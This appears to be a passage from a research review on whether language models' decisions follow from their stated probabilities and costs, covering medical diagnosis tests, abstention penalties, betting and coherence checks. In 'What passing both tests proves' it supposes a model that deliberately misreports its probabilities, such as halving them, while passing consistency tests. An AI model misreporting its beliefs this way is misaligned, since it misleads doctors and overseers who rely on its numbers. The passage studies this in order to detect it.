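The score is the smallest step between neighbouring groups whose choices differ, using the weights that make this step as large as possible. Here it is 0.3. A positive score means the choices shift consistently at every such step, and a negative score means no weights can explain them. The size of the score is less informative than its sign, because one pair of groups with nearly identical choices brings it close to zero even if the model otherwise follows its stated probabilities closely.

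Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) used a simpler check of this kind earlier, in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They asked seven models trivia questions and, in a separate interaction, offered them a search tool to use only when unsure. Since no set level of confidence counts as "unsure", they measured only whether a model searched less often as its confidence rose. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect consistency, the scores were mostly positive but well below 1. Mistral Small's stated confidence had almost no relation to its searches.

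Pal and colleagues also ran experiments with bets and with users who challenged the model's answers. Across all their experiments, the correlation between how well calibrated a model was and how consistently it acted averaged only 0.17. Seven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the result fits the example of the 100 patients, where perfect calibration did not show what the choices were based on.

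### What passing both tests proves

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions together are the strongest possible test on this kind of data, as long as the researcher assumes nothing about the model's utilities. If a model meets both, then a decision maker that truly held the stated probabilities could, with some utility function and some pattern of randomness, produce the same combinations of stated probability, true state and choice with the same frequencies. If a model violates either condition, no such decision maker exists.

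One direction of the proof follows from the arguments above. To prove the other, Yamin and colleagues construct the decision maker. Monotonicity guarantees that they can find utilities and a penalty C that reproduce how often the model chooses each option at each stated probability. Sufficiency guarantees that this decision maker's choices have the same relationship to the truth as the model's, even though it sees only the stated probability.

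Under the theorem, a model that writes random numbers and picks options at random would pass the sufficiency test, given enough data, because its choices are unrelated to the truth and show no trend. Yamin and colleagues used this example in an earlier version of the paper to show that passing doesn't prove honest reporting. In the current version, they compare a pass to a failure to falsify the report and note that a sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting.

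A model can misreport its probabilities by simply halving them. Suppose a model treats a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, so it diagnoses when its probability is above one third. If it halves its probabilities before reporting them, it will appear to diagnose above one sixth, just like an honest model that treats a missed case as five times as bad. The model passes both tests, because the halved numbers keep the same order and separate the same patients. Outcome data would show that the reported probabilities are too low, but an honest model that underestimates the risk would also report probabilities that are too low. A researcher who knew that the model's cost ratio was 2 could detect the misreporting from the threshold of one sixth.

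### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The first two tasks use real patient data, and the other two use statistical models built by an expert in pediatric medicine. They drew 200 cases for each task and repeated every question five times. They tested GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, which gives 16 combinations of task and model. The decision prompt stated no costs. It asked whether the model could decide and what it would choose if it had to.

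All 16 combinations failed the sufficiency test. Yamin and colleagues used conditional mutual information to measure the link between decision and illness that remained after accounting for the stated probability. This measure is zero when the stated probability is sufficient, and every estimate was clearly above zero. To see how much this mattered, they trained one statistical model to predict illness from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared prediction error, averaged over the four tasks, and in how many tasks the monotonicity score was clearly positive.

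| | Error reduction | 95% interval | Strictly consistent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 2 of 4 |

Yamin and colleagues describe the failures of the strongest models as small, but a small percentage reduction in squared error can correspond to a difference in risk that matters to a doctor. In the example of the 100 patients, adding the decision reduces the error by 9.3%. If 20 of the 50 diagnosed patients and 10 of the other 50 were ill, the reduction would be about 5%. With 24 and 6, it would be about 15%. So even at 5%, patients with the same stated probability could have a 40% or a 20% risk, depending on what the model decided. The percentage is small because most of the prediction error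 comes from not knowing which individual patients are ill, which no reported probability could remove.

The failures also varied widely between tasks. The average error reduction was 16.3% for heart disease and 2.1% for fever. On diabetes, it was about 30% for Llama and below 1% for the other three models. The reduction was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations of model and task. For DeepSeek-R1 on colic, adding the decision made the predictions 3.5% worse, although the mutual information was well above zero. The error reduction is the more cautious measure because it counts only improvements on patients the statistical model has not seen.

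Noise in the reports could explain part of the leftover information. When the researchers repeated a question, the stated probabilities varied with a standard deviation of about 0.10 on average. If a model has a stable estimate but reports it with an error of that size, its decision in another conversation acts as a second reading of the same estimate, and two readings predict illness better than one. The model would then fail the test even though both answers came from one estimate. Averaging the five reports for each patient before running the test would reduce this problem. Smolin and Wilder used a belief inferred from all 16 of a model's answers instead of a single report. They found average violations below 5%, on a different scale, for the most capable models in their study, though the 16 answers included the decisions themselves.

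Poor calibration doesn't explain the failures. Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the stated probabilities to match the observed frequencies of illness, and all 16 combinations still failed. The estimated leftover information increased in 15 of them. Recalibration changes the probability given to a group of patients but can't separate the ill from the healthy within the group. For the 100 patients in the example, the probability would stay at 0.30.

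Llama's stated probabilities also depended partly on the wording of the prompt, so a user can't read them purely as its beliefs about a patient. In one version of the prompt, Yamin and colleagues told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, a rule under which an honest report gets the best expected score. This typically changed the reports of GPT-5 with high reasoning by 0.07, which is within its normal variation between repeats. It typically changed Llama's by 0.22, more than twice its normal variation.

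The monotonicity results were better. Nine of the 16 combinations had scores clearly above zero, six had scores compatible with zero, and only Llama on fever showed a violation, with a score of −0.011. None of the four models was strictly consistent on diabetes. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, adding the decision didn't change the diabetes predictions at all. That would happen if it made nearly the same decision for every patient, in which case neither test would be very informative.

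Llama's results on colic show why both tests are necessary. Llama had the highest monotonicity score of all 16 combinations, 0.27, and also the most leftover information by the mutual-information measure. Its decisions shifted consistently with its stated probabilities but also contained information about the infants that those probabilities lacked.

### Whether the stated probabilities agree with each other

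Another way to check stated probabilities is to ask whether they are *coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of probability when taken together. Yamin and colleagues test the law of iterated expectation, which links a patient's overall risk to the risk after a further finding z:

$$P(\theta \mid x) = \sum_j P(z_j \mid x)\, P(\theta \mid x, z_j)$$

Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.30 probability of heart disease before a heart scan. It puts the chance of an abnormal scan at 0.4, and the probability of disease at 0.60 after an abnormal scan and 0.05 after a normal one. The last three numbers imply an overall risk of 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.27, which is 0.03 below the stated 0.30, so the model's probabilities are incoherent.

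A model can be coherent and still fail the sufficiency test. If it writes 0.30 for every patient and every possible scan result, its reports satisfy the law, but its choices may still distinguish between patients. Incoherent reports can also be faithful. A model might give "ill" 0.30 and "healthy" 0.80, and use exactly those two numbers to weigh its options. Yamin and colleagues therefore treat coherence as a separate property, and their results support this. The models' reports were typically much less coherent than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and the models that did well on the decision tests were not necessarily the more coherent ones.

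The best models of late 2026 are nearly coherent on tests like this. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records, such as the past accuracy of a news source. In separate conversations, Potash asked for the probability that a new claim from the source was true, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful or careless. The direct answer about the claim differed from the one implied by the other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The gaps were larger for weaker models and for questions that described the evidence only in words.

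Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from contradictory ones. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly changed direction with the wording, so averaging several answers would remove much of the gap. Gemini's gaps tended to persist across wordings, so its judgments themselves conflicted. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, partly because two conflicting answers can't both be right. But coherence didn't guarantee accuracy, and even GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were on average about four times further from the truth than from each other, measured in log-odds.

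The way a researcher obtains the probabilities also affects how coherent they are. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Their sum was off by 0.122 on average when Qwen wrote the probabilities out, and by 0.293 when the researchers used the probability that its next word would be "yes". With the second method, Qwen gave both a statement and its negation less than 0.5 in 196 of 480 pairs, so a program with a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected both. A calibration check that uses only one form of the question can't detect this inconsistency.

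Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, was off by only 0.064, but it gave too much probability to single labels. When exactly one of three labels applied, its probabilities for the three added up to 1.14 on average.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, describe incoherence in terms of bets. Someone who assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two mutually exclusive events should be willing to pay 1.10 in total for two bets that together return at most 1, and so loses money whatever happens. Filbry and colleagues look for such contradictions across separate conversations and within a single one, which they treat as the less demanding test. In a single conversation, the model can adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones, so coherence there is weaker evidence of a stable underlying belief.

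Coherent probabilities don't guarantee good decisions either. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to update its probabilities on new evidence. Updates that broke the rules of probability often led to better results on later tasks than exact calculations from the model's own numbers. They take this as a sign that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is partly wrong, so exact calculations carry its errors forward.

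## Whether choices follow from stated probabilities when the payoffs are known

Yamin and colleagues' tests allow for any utilities, so a model that diagnoses once its stated probability reaches 0.17 and one that waits until 0.90 can both pass. If the researcher sets the payoffs, these determine the decision threshold, so only one choice is consistent with each stated probability.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, built a test of this kind called RiskEval. The model sees a question and can either answer it or abstain. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining earns nothing. If the model's answer has a probability c of being right, answering earns on average

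$$c - (1 - c)L = (1 + L)c - L$$

which is positive only when c is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 10, this threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. A model that is 0.67 confident would lose 2.63 points on average by answering (0.67 − 0.33 × 10), so it should abstain. With a penalty of 0.1, it should answer whenever its confidence is above 0.09.

*Policy consistency* is the share of questions on which the model makes the choice with the highest expected score, given its stated confidence. *Regret* is the number of points it expects to lose by making a different choice, given the same confidence. In the example, answering has a regret of 2.63. Dividing by 1 + L makes regrets comparable across penalties and gives 0.24, the distance between the stated confidence of 0.67 and the threshold of 0.91.

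### Models that kept answering

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100, which raises the confidence threshold for answering from 0.09 to 0.99, but the models abstained about as often at every penalty. Their stated confidence also stayed about the same, which is appropriate because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right.

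The table shows scores for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Each score is the average points divided by 1 + L. The last column shows the scores when a program reads the stated confidence and applies the threshold.

| | Average confidence | Consistent choices | Score from own choices | Score from the program's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 25.6% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
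| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19.2% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.76 | 11.9% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40.3% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 61.9% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

Wang and colleagues also told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain, but this hardly changed abstention, regret or consistency.

The program improved the score of all ten models, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the stated confidence is useful but unused. These questions give only weak evidence that it is useful. A program that always abstained would score 0, and all ten models scored below 0 even with the threshold applied, so most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions, regardless of which ones the program dropped. On GPQA Diamond, the best score at high penalties was only 0.007.

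Using a program to apply the threshold to a model's stated confidence can even lower the model's score. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence on GSM8K averaged 0.81, which was lower than its accuracy, and the program reduced its score from 0.434 to 0.425 across all penalties. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a larger loss in small open models. A program that calibrated their confidence on one set of trivia questions and then applied a threshold of 0.75 to another set scored worse than always abstaining.

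Policy consistency also favours overconfident models. A model that answered everything and always wrote 0.999 would be perfectly consistent at every penalty tested. Llama 4 Maverick came close on GSM8K, with an average confidence of 0.999 and 99.8% consistency. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest consistency in the table partly because it often wrote confidence high enough to justify answering, and its score stayed low under the program because many of those answers were wrong. A high consistency score may therefore reflect only high stated confidence, although a low score does show that the stated confidence doesn't explain the choices.

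### Models that declined good contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion. They offered models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families a series of contracts to write short Python programs. The model earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for a wrong one. It wrote, in a single line, its chance of success and then whether it accepted the contract.

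Barkan and colleagues gave each model 512 series of nine contracts and showed it the results of its earlier contracts. All the models could solve the same half of the tasks and none could solve the other half, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning to keep them from solving a task before estimating their chance of solving it.

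Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time and, in each group, looked for the threshold of stated probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. For every model, these thresholds correctly classified nearly all decisions. They conclude that the models chose approximately rationally given their own estimates, but made poor decisions because the estimates were too high.

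The thresholds also imply a utility for each amount of money. At the threshold p_T, the model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1 - p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Suppose a model with no profit so far accepts a bet only when its stated probability of success is above 0.80. If 0 dollars has a utility of 0 and 1 dollar has a utility of 1, then losing a dollar has a utility of −4, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. The model gives the loss four times as much weight as the gain. This is *risk aversion*, and Barkan and colleagues found it in every model at every level of profit.

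They count it as further evidence of rationality that all the utility functions rise with profit. But rearranging the equation gives

$$u(w+1) - u(w) = \frac{1 - p_T}{p_T}\,\bigl[u(w) - u(w-1)\bigr]$$

and the fraction is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1. The method would therefore find a rising utility function whatever the thresholds were. The real evidence is how well the thresholds separate the decisions, and that is also easier for some models than others. If a model accepts 95% of contracts, a threshold of zero classifies 95% of its decisions correctly.

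Barkan and colleagues told the models to maximize profit, which means accepting any contract with a chance of success above 0.50. If a model states a 0.70 chance, accepting has an expected profit of $0.40, so declining is inconsistent by RiskEval's standard. These models took fewer risks than their stated probabilities justified, the opposite of what RiskEval found.

The prompt is another possible reason, besides risk aversion. It told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. A model could follow this advice by acting on a lower probability than the one it states. From the fifth contract onwards, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted about half. Its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, and its profits rose. A program that accepted every contract with a stated probability above 0.50 would probably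 have undone that improvement.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder make 16 requests per case rather than relying on a single stated probability and choice. They use 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model decides whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which one player has a hidden hostile role, and decides whether to vote against a particular player. In the third, it predicts which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

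Three of the 16 requests are for a probability, as a number or on a five-step scale. One is for a decision without stated payoffs. The other twelve set the payoffs, using four thresholds, each framed in three ways. For example, with a threshold of one third, the model may be told to act if the probability is above 33.3%, that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet wins 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. Someone who cares only about the expected score would make the same choice in all three framings.

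Smolin and Wilder then assume that one hidden belief z lies behind all the answers to a case. The stated probability scatters around z, and for each decision request

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(\text{act} \mid z) = \alpha + \beta \operatorname{logit}(z)$$

where logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds, z/(1 − z). The fitted threshold is the belief at which the model acts half the time, and β sets how sharply it switches. With a threshold of 0.20 and a belief of 0.30, a model acts about 75% of the time if β is 2 and over 99% of the time if β is 10. The weaker models had gradual curves, and the stronger ones came closer to a sharp switch.

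To test the idea, the researchers inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. In the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also worked for a framing or domain that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Using two numbers for z instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

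They also used this method to measure how much of the gain over guessing one stated probability recovers, which is over 90% in the best models. For example, suppose the belief inferred from all the other answers orders 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone orders 86% correctly. Guessing would order 50% correctly, so the gains are 40 and 36 percentage points, and the stated probability recovers 36/40, or 90%, of the gain.

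A model can score high without following the stated payoffs. If it acted only above a probability of 0.60 when told to act above 0.20, its decisions would still be easy to predict from its beliefs. The measure also leaves out any request that a model answers the same way in every case, because there is then no order to predict, so a model that always acted, whatever the payoffs, would not lose points for it.

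The fitted thresholds, which Smolin and Wilder show for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra, are the better check. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were the closest to those in its instructions and changed little with the framing. The weaker models' thresholds were further off and depended on the framing, and these models often acted only at a higher probability when the action was a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities, so that their stated numbers and their choices both express those beliefs imperfectly.

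In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which passage came before them. Probabilities usually predicted decisions better when both followed the same passage. A probability stated in a fresh conversation can therefore differ from the belief behind a decision because the model reasoned differently the second time.

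### Bets against the model's own forecast

Pal and colleagues asked for forecasts and bets in separate conversations and found the worst mismatch of the four studies. They began with a fair coin and a market that gave heads a probability of 0.25. Betting $100 on heads at that price returns $400 half the time, so a model that maximizes expected money should bet everything. A model with logarithmic utility, for which each extra dollar matters less, should bet a third of its money. GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models got every version exactly right. Of the seven models tested, only Gemma 2 9B ever bet on the wrong side.

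The researchers then used 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They asked each model for a probability, and separately showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its own beliefs. A model that forecasts 0.60 when the market's probability is 0.45 should bet on "yes". Every model bet on the side favoured by its forecast at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their own forecasts more often than not. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been.

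Some of these mismatches could be noise. A model that forecasts 0.47 one time and 0.43 the next will switch sides if the market is at 0.45. But pure noise would produce mismatches at most half the time, so noise alone can't explain the GPT models' results. Each model also bet consistently, choosing the same side under both kinds of utility about 90% of the time. Seeing the market's probability may have changed the models' estimates, but moving an estimate towards the market's should make the bet smaller, not reverse it. The only worked example in the betting prompt that Pal and colleagues publish is a bet on "yes". A bias towards "yes" could produce the pattern if the models' forecasts were mostly below the market's.

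### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they apply different standards. Wang and colleagues fix the threshold, while Barkan and colleagues accept whichever one fits the model's choices. RiskEval's models would still fail under a more lenient standard, though. If a model's utility rises with points, a higher penalty must raise its threshold, whatever its attitude to risk. The near-constant abstention rates would make sense only if losing a hundred points were hardly worse for the model than losing one.

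**Model strength** explains some of the rest. Smolin and Wilder's results improve steadily with general capability. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between a model's performance on a task and its consistency averaged 0.51, compared with 0.17 for calibration. There were clear exceptions. When a user told the models that their answers were wrong, GPT-4o mini was far more likely than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro to defend the answers it was confident about, with consistency scores of 0.88 and 0.44 respectively.

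Another possible explanation is that models answer out of habit, as Wang and colleagues suspect. Their prompt may have encouraged this, because it asked for the model's "best answer" and mentioned abstaining only in the scoring rule. Moon tested the effect of such wording on 12 versions of small open models. The models scored 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so they should have answered only when their chance of being right was above t. When t was 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions. After Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%.

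Adding one sentence broke the habit, but the models still didn't follow the threshold. Raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention. Instead, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added sentence and by 5.5 points without it. On up to 40% of questions, one model made combinations of choices that no fixed belief could produce if the model followed the rule, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

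Moon's models may have had poor estimates of their own accuracy, so Moon also gave them the probability directly. The prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, stated the chance that it was correct and asked whether to give that answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average score was 0.037. It rose to 0.182 when Moon removed the question and left only the numbers. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better with a supplied probability (0.46 and 0.31), but raising the threshold hardly changed how often they abstained on their own answers.

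These results suggest that whether a model's choices follow from its stated probabilities depends on the type of task. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of someone who maximizes expected payoff, while the leading conversational models' choices correlated at below 0.5. Reasoning models can evidently do this arithmetic when the gambles are written out. Yet DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode had the lowest consistency of all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam. A model may skip the calculation on a trivia or exam question because the question doesn't look like a gamble.

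Smolin and Wilder's tasks avoid this difficulty because they concern outside events and state both actions. They also use only low thresholds, from 5% to 33.3%, while the models in RiskEval failed mainly at thresholds above 90%. GPT-5.6 Terra's good results therefore don't show that it would abstain when it should. However, task type can't fully explain the difference in results, because Pal and colleagues' bets were also about outside events.

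It may also matter whether a model states its probability before or after it chooses. In Barkan and colleagues' study, models stated their probability just before deciding, so the decision could depend on it directly. RiskEval's prompt asked for the answer before the confidence. Neither study tried the reverse order. Moon cites an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues in which leading models chose better when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected value in separate steps.

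Framing affects the threshold even when the payoffs are the same. The models Moon tested abstained on 24% of questions when the 0.75 rule was expressed as point penalties, and on 35% and 10% in two paraphrases. Ge and colleagues found that conversational models often changed their choices when the same gamble was presented as a loss instead of a gain, or when the options were reordered, while reasoning models rarely did.

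Whether a model follows a confidence threshold can depend on the prompt's wording. In another part of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told four models to answer only if their confidence was above a given percentage. The models abstained more as the percentage rose, although Moon notes that GPT-4o already abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. With the original prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most at a threshold of 100%. Gemma can therefore follow a threshold when given a suitable prompt, but users can't assume it will do so with an ordinary one.

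### Results from later in 2026

GPT-5.6 Terra provides the best evidence that newer models choose in line with their stated probabilities, but other results from the second half of 2026 are less encouraging. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) asked 12 leading models about market movements that nobody could predict. As Aggarwal added more professional-looking market data, the share of cases in which the models committed to a direction rose from 6.5% to 54.0%, while their stated probabilities barely moved. Invented data had almost the same effect as real data. If the payoffs stay the same, such small changes in stated probabilities can't explain so large a rise in commitments.

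In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four leading models made similar forecasts for the tournament's 104 matches but differed sharply in how disciplined their betting was. A user could not have predicted from the forecasts alone which model would bet carefully.

A model's stated confidence may also predict its choice better than it predicts whether its answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that, on all four datasets tested, the confidence of the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b was a better predictor of whether it would abstain than of whether its answer was right. This makes the number useful for forecasting the model's behaviour but misleading as the chance that the answer is correct, because it partly measures how willing the model is to answer.

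## Whether stated utilities match the trade-offs in the model's choices

In RiskEval and the experiments with bets, researchers set the payoffs, so they knew which choice followed from each stated probability. Most real decisions have no set payoffs. A doctor can ask a model how it weighs a missed case against a false alarm, and the model will give a number. Checking that number requires a second estimate of the same trade-off, inferred from the model's decisions.

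Economists call a trade-off inferred from choices a *revealed preference*. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) infer these trade-offs in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using the same four models and four medical tasks as in their test of stated probabilities.

### Inferring costs from decisions

Suppose a model reports that missing a case is 10 times as bad as raising a false alarm. To minimise expected loss, it should then diagnose the disease whenever the probability is above 1/(10 + 1), or about 0.09. But across several hundred patients, it diagnoses the disease only when its stated probability is above 0.40. A threshold of p implies that a missed case is (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm, so the model's decisions imply a ratio of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. The two ratios lead to different decisions for every patient with a probability between 0.09 and 0.40.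 At 0.30, if a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, diagnosing has an expected loss of 0.7. Not diagnosing has an expected loss of 3.0 under the reported ratio and 0.45 under the implied one, so diagnosing is better only under the reported ratio.

Real models don't switch at a single point, so Yamin and colleagues fit a *logit model*, a standard formula in economics for choices that are partly random. At a stated probability p, it gives option a the probability

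$$\Pr(a \mid p) = \frac{e^{-L_a(p)}}{\sum_{b} e^{-L_b(p)}}$$

where L_a(p) is the expected cost of the option. Diagnosing the disease costs c_FP(1 − p) on average, ruling it out costs c_FN p, and deferring the decision costs c_D whatever the truth is. A program searches for the three costs that make the model's actual decisions as probable as possible.

The decisions determine only the ratios between these costs. With costs of 15 for a missed case and 10 for a false alarm, and no option to defer, the formula predicts a diagnosis for 8% of patients at a probability of 0.30, 50% at 0.40 and 92% at 0.50. With costs of 3 and 2, the figures are 38%, 50% and 62%. The switching point stays at 0.40 because the ratio is still 1.5. Larger costs and less randomness in the model's choices both make the switch sharper, so their effects can't be separated in the data. Yamin and colleagues therefore report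 the costs of a missed case and of deferring as multiples of the cost of a false alarm.

A model that defers over a wider range of probabilities has a lower implied cost of deferring. For example, if a missed case costs 1.5 and deferring costs 0.3, the best policy is to rule the disease out when its probability is below 0.20, diagnose it above 0.70 and defer in between.

### Reported costs and inferred costs

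Yamin and colleagues also asked each model directly for its costs, once for the task in general and again for particular patients. They then worked out which decision each set of costs called for, given the model's stated probability, and counted how often the model had made that decision. The reported costs matched 24% to 60% of decisions, compared with 61% to 82% for the inferred costs.

| | Costs reported for the task | Costs reported for the patient | Costs inferred from decisions |
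|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

All four models tended to rate a missed case as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their choices implied, like the model in the invented example. Both versions of GPT-5 also rated deferring as worse than their choices implied.

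The comparison favours the inferred costs, because the program fitted them to the same decisions. But in three of the 16 combinations of model and task, the costs that the model reported for the task matched more decisions than the inferred ones. One was GPT-5 with high reasoning on infant colic, where the reported costs matched 64.4% of decisions and the inferred costs matched 60.8%. The other two involved Llama. This can happen because the program maximizes the probability of the decisions, not the number of matches. Llama's low scores may be due more to its decisions, which even the fitted costs describe poorly, than to its reports.

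A fitted utility function is worth interpreting only if it predicts choices well. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, make this point about earlier work on models' attitudes to risk. They fitted many kinds of utility function to the choices six small models made between pairs of gambles. The best function predicted 94% of one model's choices but only 60% of another's, compared with 50% for guessing.

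The largest mismatch in the medical study was for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, where the inferred costs matched 98.6% of decisions and the reported costs matched none. Yamin and colleagues note that some models almost always deferred, which could produce both figures, because a low cost of deferring would match nearly every decision and a high one would match none. The decision prompt may have encouraged deferral, because a model counted as deferring if it answered that it couldn't decide. It might answer that way because the patient description was too short, regardless of the costs it would report. But even without diabetes, this version of GPT-5's reported costs matched only 32% of decisions on average, compared with 77% for the inferred costs.

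Models can report some trade-offs better than this. Plunkett and colleagues trained preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but also tested preferences the models already had, such as which of two breakfast cereals the fictional convict Jean Valjean would prefer. For these existing preferences, the weights the models reported for each attribute correlated with the weights implied by their choices at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. Training the models to report other weights correctly raised these correlations to 0.71 and 0.70.

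*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) defines faithfulness as the correlation between a model's actual and reported weights. This measure is less strict than counting matched decisions. For example, actual weights of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with reported weights of 1, 5 and 9, even though the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest is three times as large in the reported weights. An error of that size in how a model weighs missed cases against false alarms would change many diagnoses.

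### What the inference assumes about the stated probabilities

The inferred trade-off ratio may be wrong if the stated probabilities are wrong. This ratio, (1 − p)/p, is the inverse of the odds at which the model switches. If the odds a model states are always k times the odds it acts on, its real ratio is k times the inferred one. For the invented model to have a real ratio of 10, it would have to state a probability of 0.40 when acting on 0.09, overstating the odds almost sevenfold. A smaller bias would explain only part of the gap.

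Yamin and colleagues checked how sensitive their results were to noise. Adding random errors that changed the stated probabilities by about 10% on average moved the inferred ratios by at most 2.5%. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.05, only about half the variation between a model's repeated reports, but averaging five reports per patient also moved the ratios by less than 2%. Random noise is therefore unlikely to explain the mismatch. Neither check would detect a consistent bias, such as that of the model described earlier, which halves its probabilities before reporting them.

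The researchers also tried probabilities that the models stated after reading a set of costs. For decisions made under the same costs, the inferred ratio of the cost of a missed case to that of a false alarm typically changed by 0.12 to 0.20 for three of the models and by 0.59 for Llama, so Llama's inferred costs are the least reliable. The sufficiency test showed that all four models' decisions also contained information missing from the stated probabilities, so no cost ratio could fully explain them.

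Showing the model a probability when it decides can reduce the uncertainty. Yamin and colleagues put the probability a model had stated in one conversation into the decision prompt of another. A single set of costs for each task then matched 85% to 100% of decisions, and GPT-5 with high reasoning reached 100% on all four tasks. With the true probability in the prompt, the range was 90% to 99%. The one exception was GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on the diabetes task. It had almost always made the same decision before, and its consistency fell from 98.6% to 72.0% when the prompt contained its own estimate.

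However, the costs that fitted these decisions were different. The models became more decisive, so the implied cost of deferring rose. In the earlier example, raising that cost from 0.3 to 0.45 would shrink the deferral range from 0.20–0.70 to 0.30–0.55. A hospital that inferred a model's costs from ordinary prompts could therefore mispredict the model's decisions when a patient's record included a probability.

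Yamin and colleagues conclude that the written probability changes the model's effective preferences as well as its information. To test this, they predicted how much each model's money-like "loss" would fall if it used the true probabilities and kept its old costs. These predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual reductions (−0.26). Predictions that used newly inferred costs had a much stronger, positive correlation (0.75), partly because the researchers had inferred those costs from the same decisions that produced the reductions.

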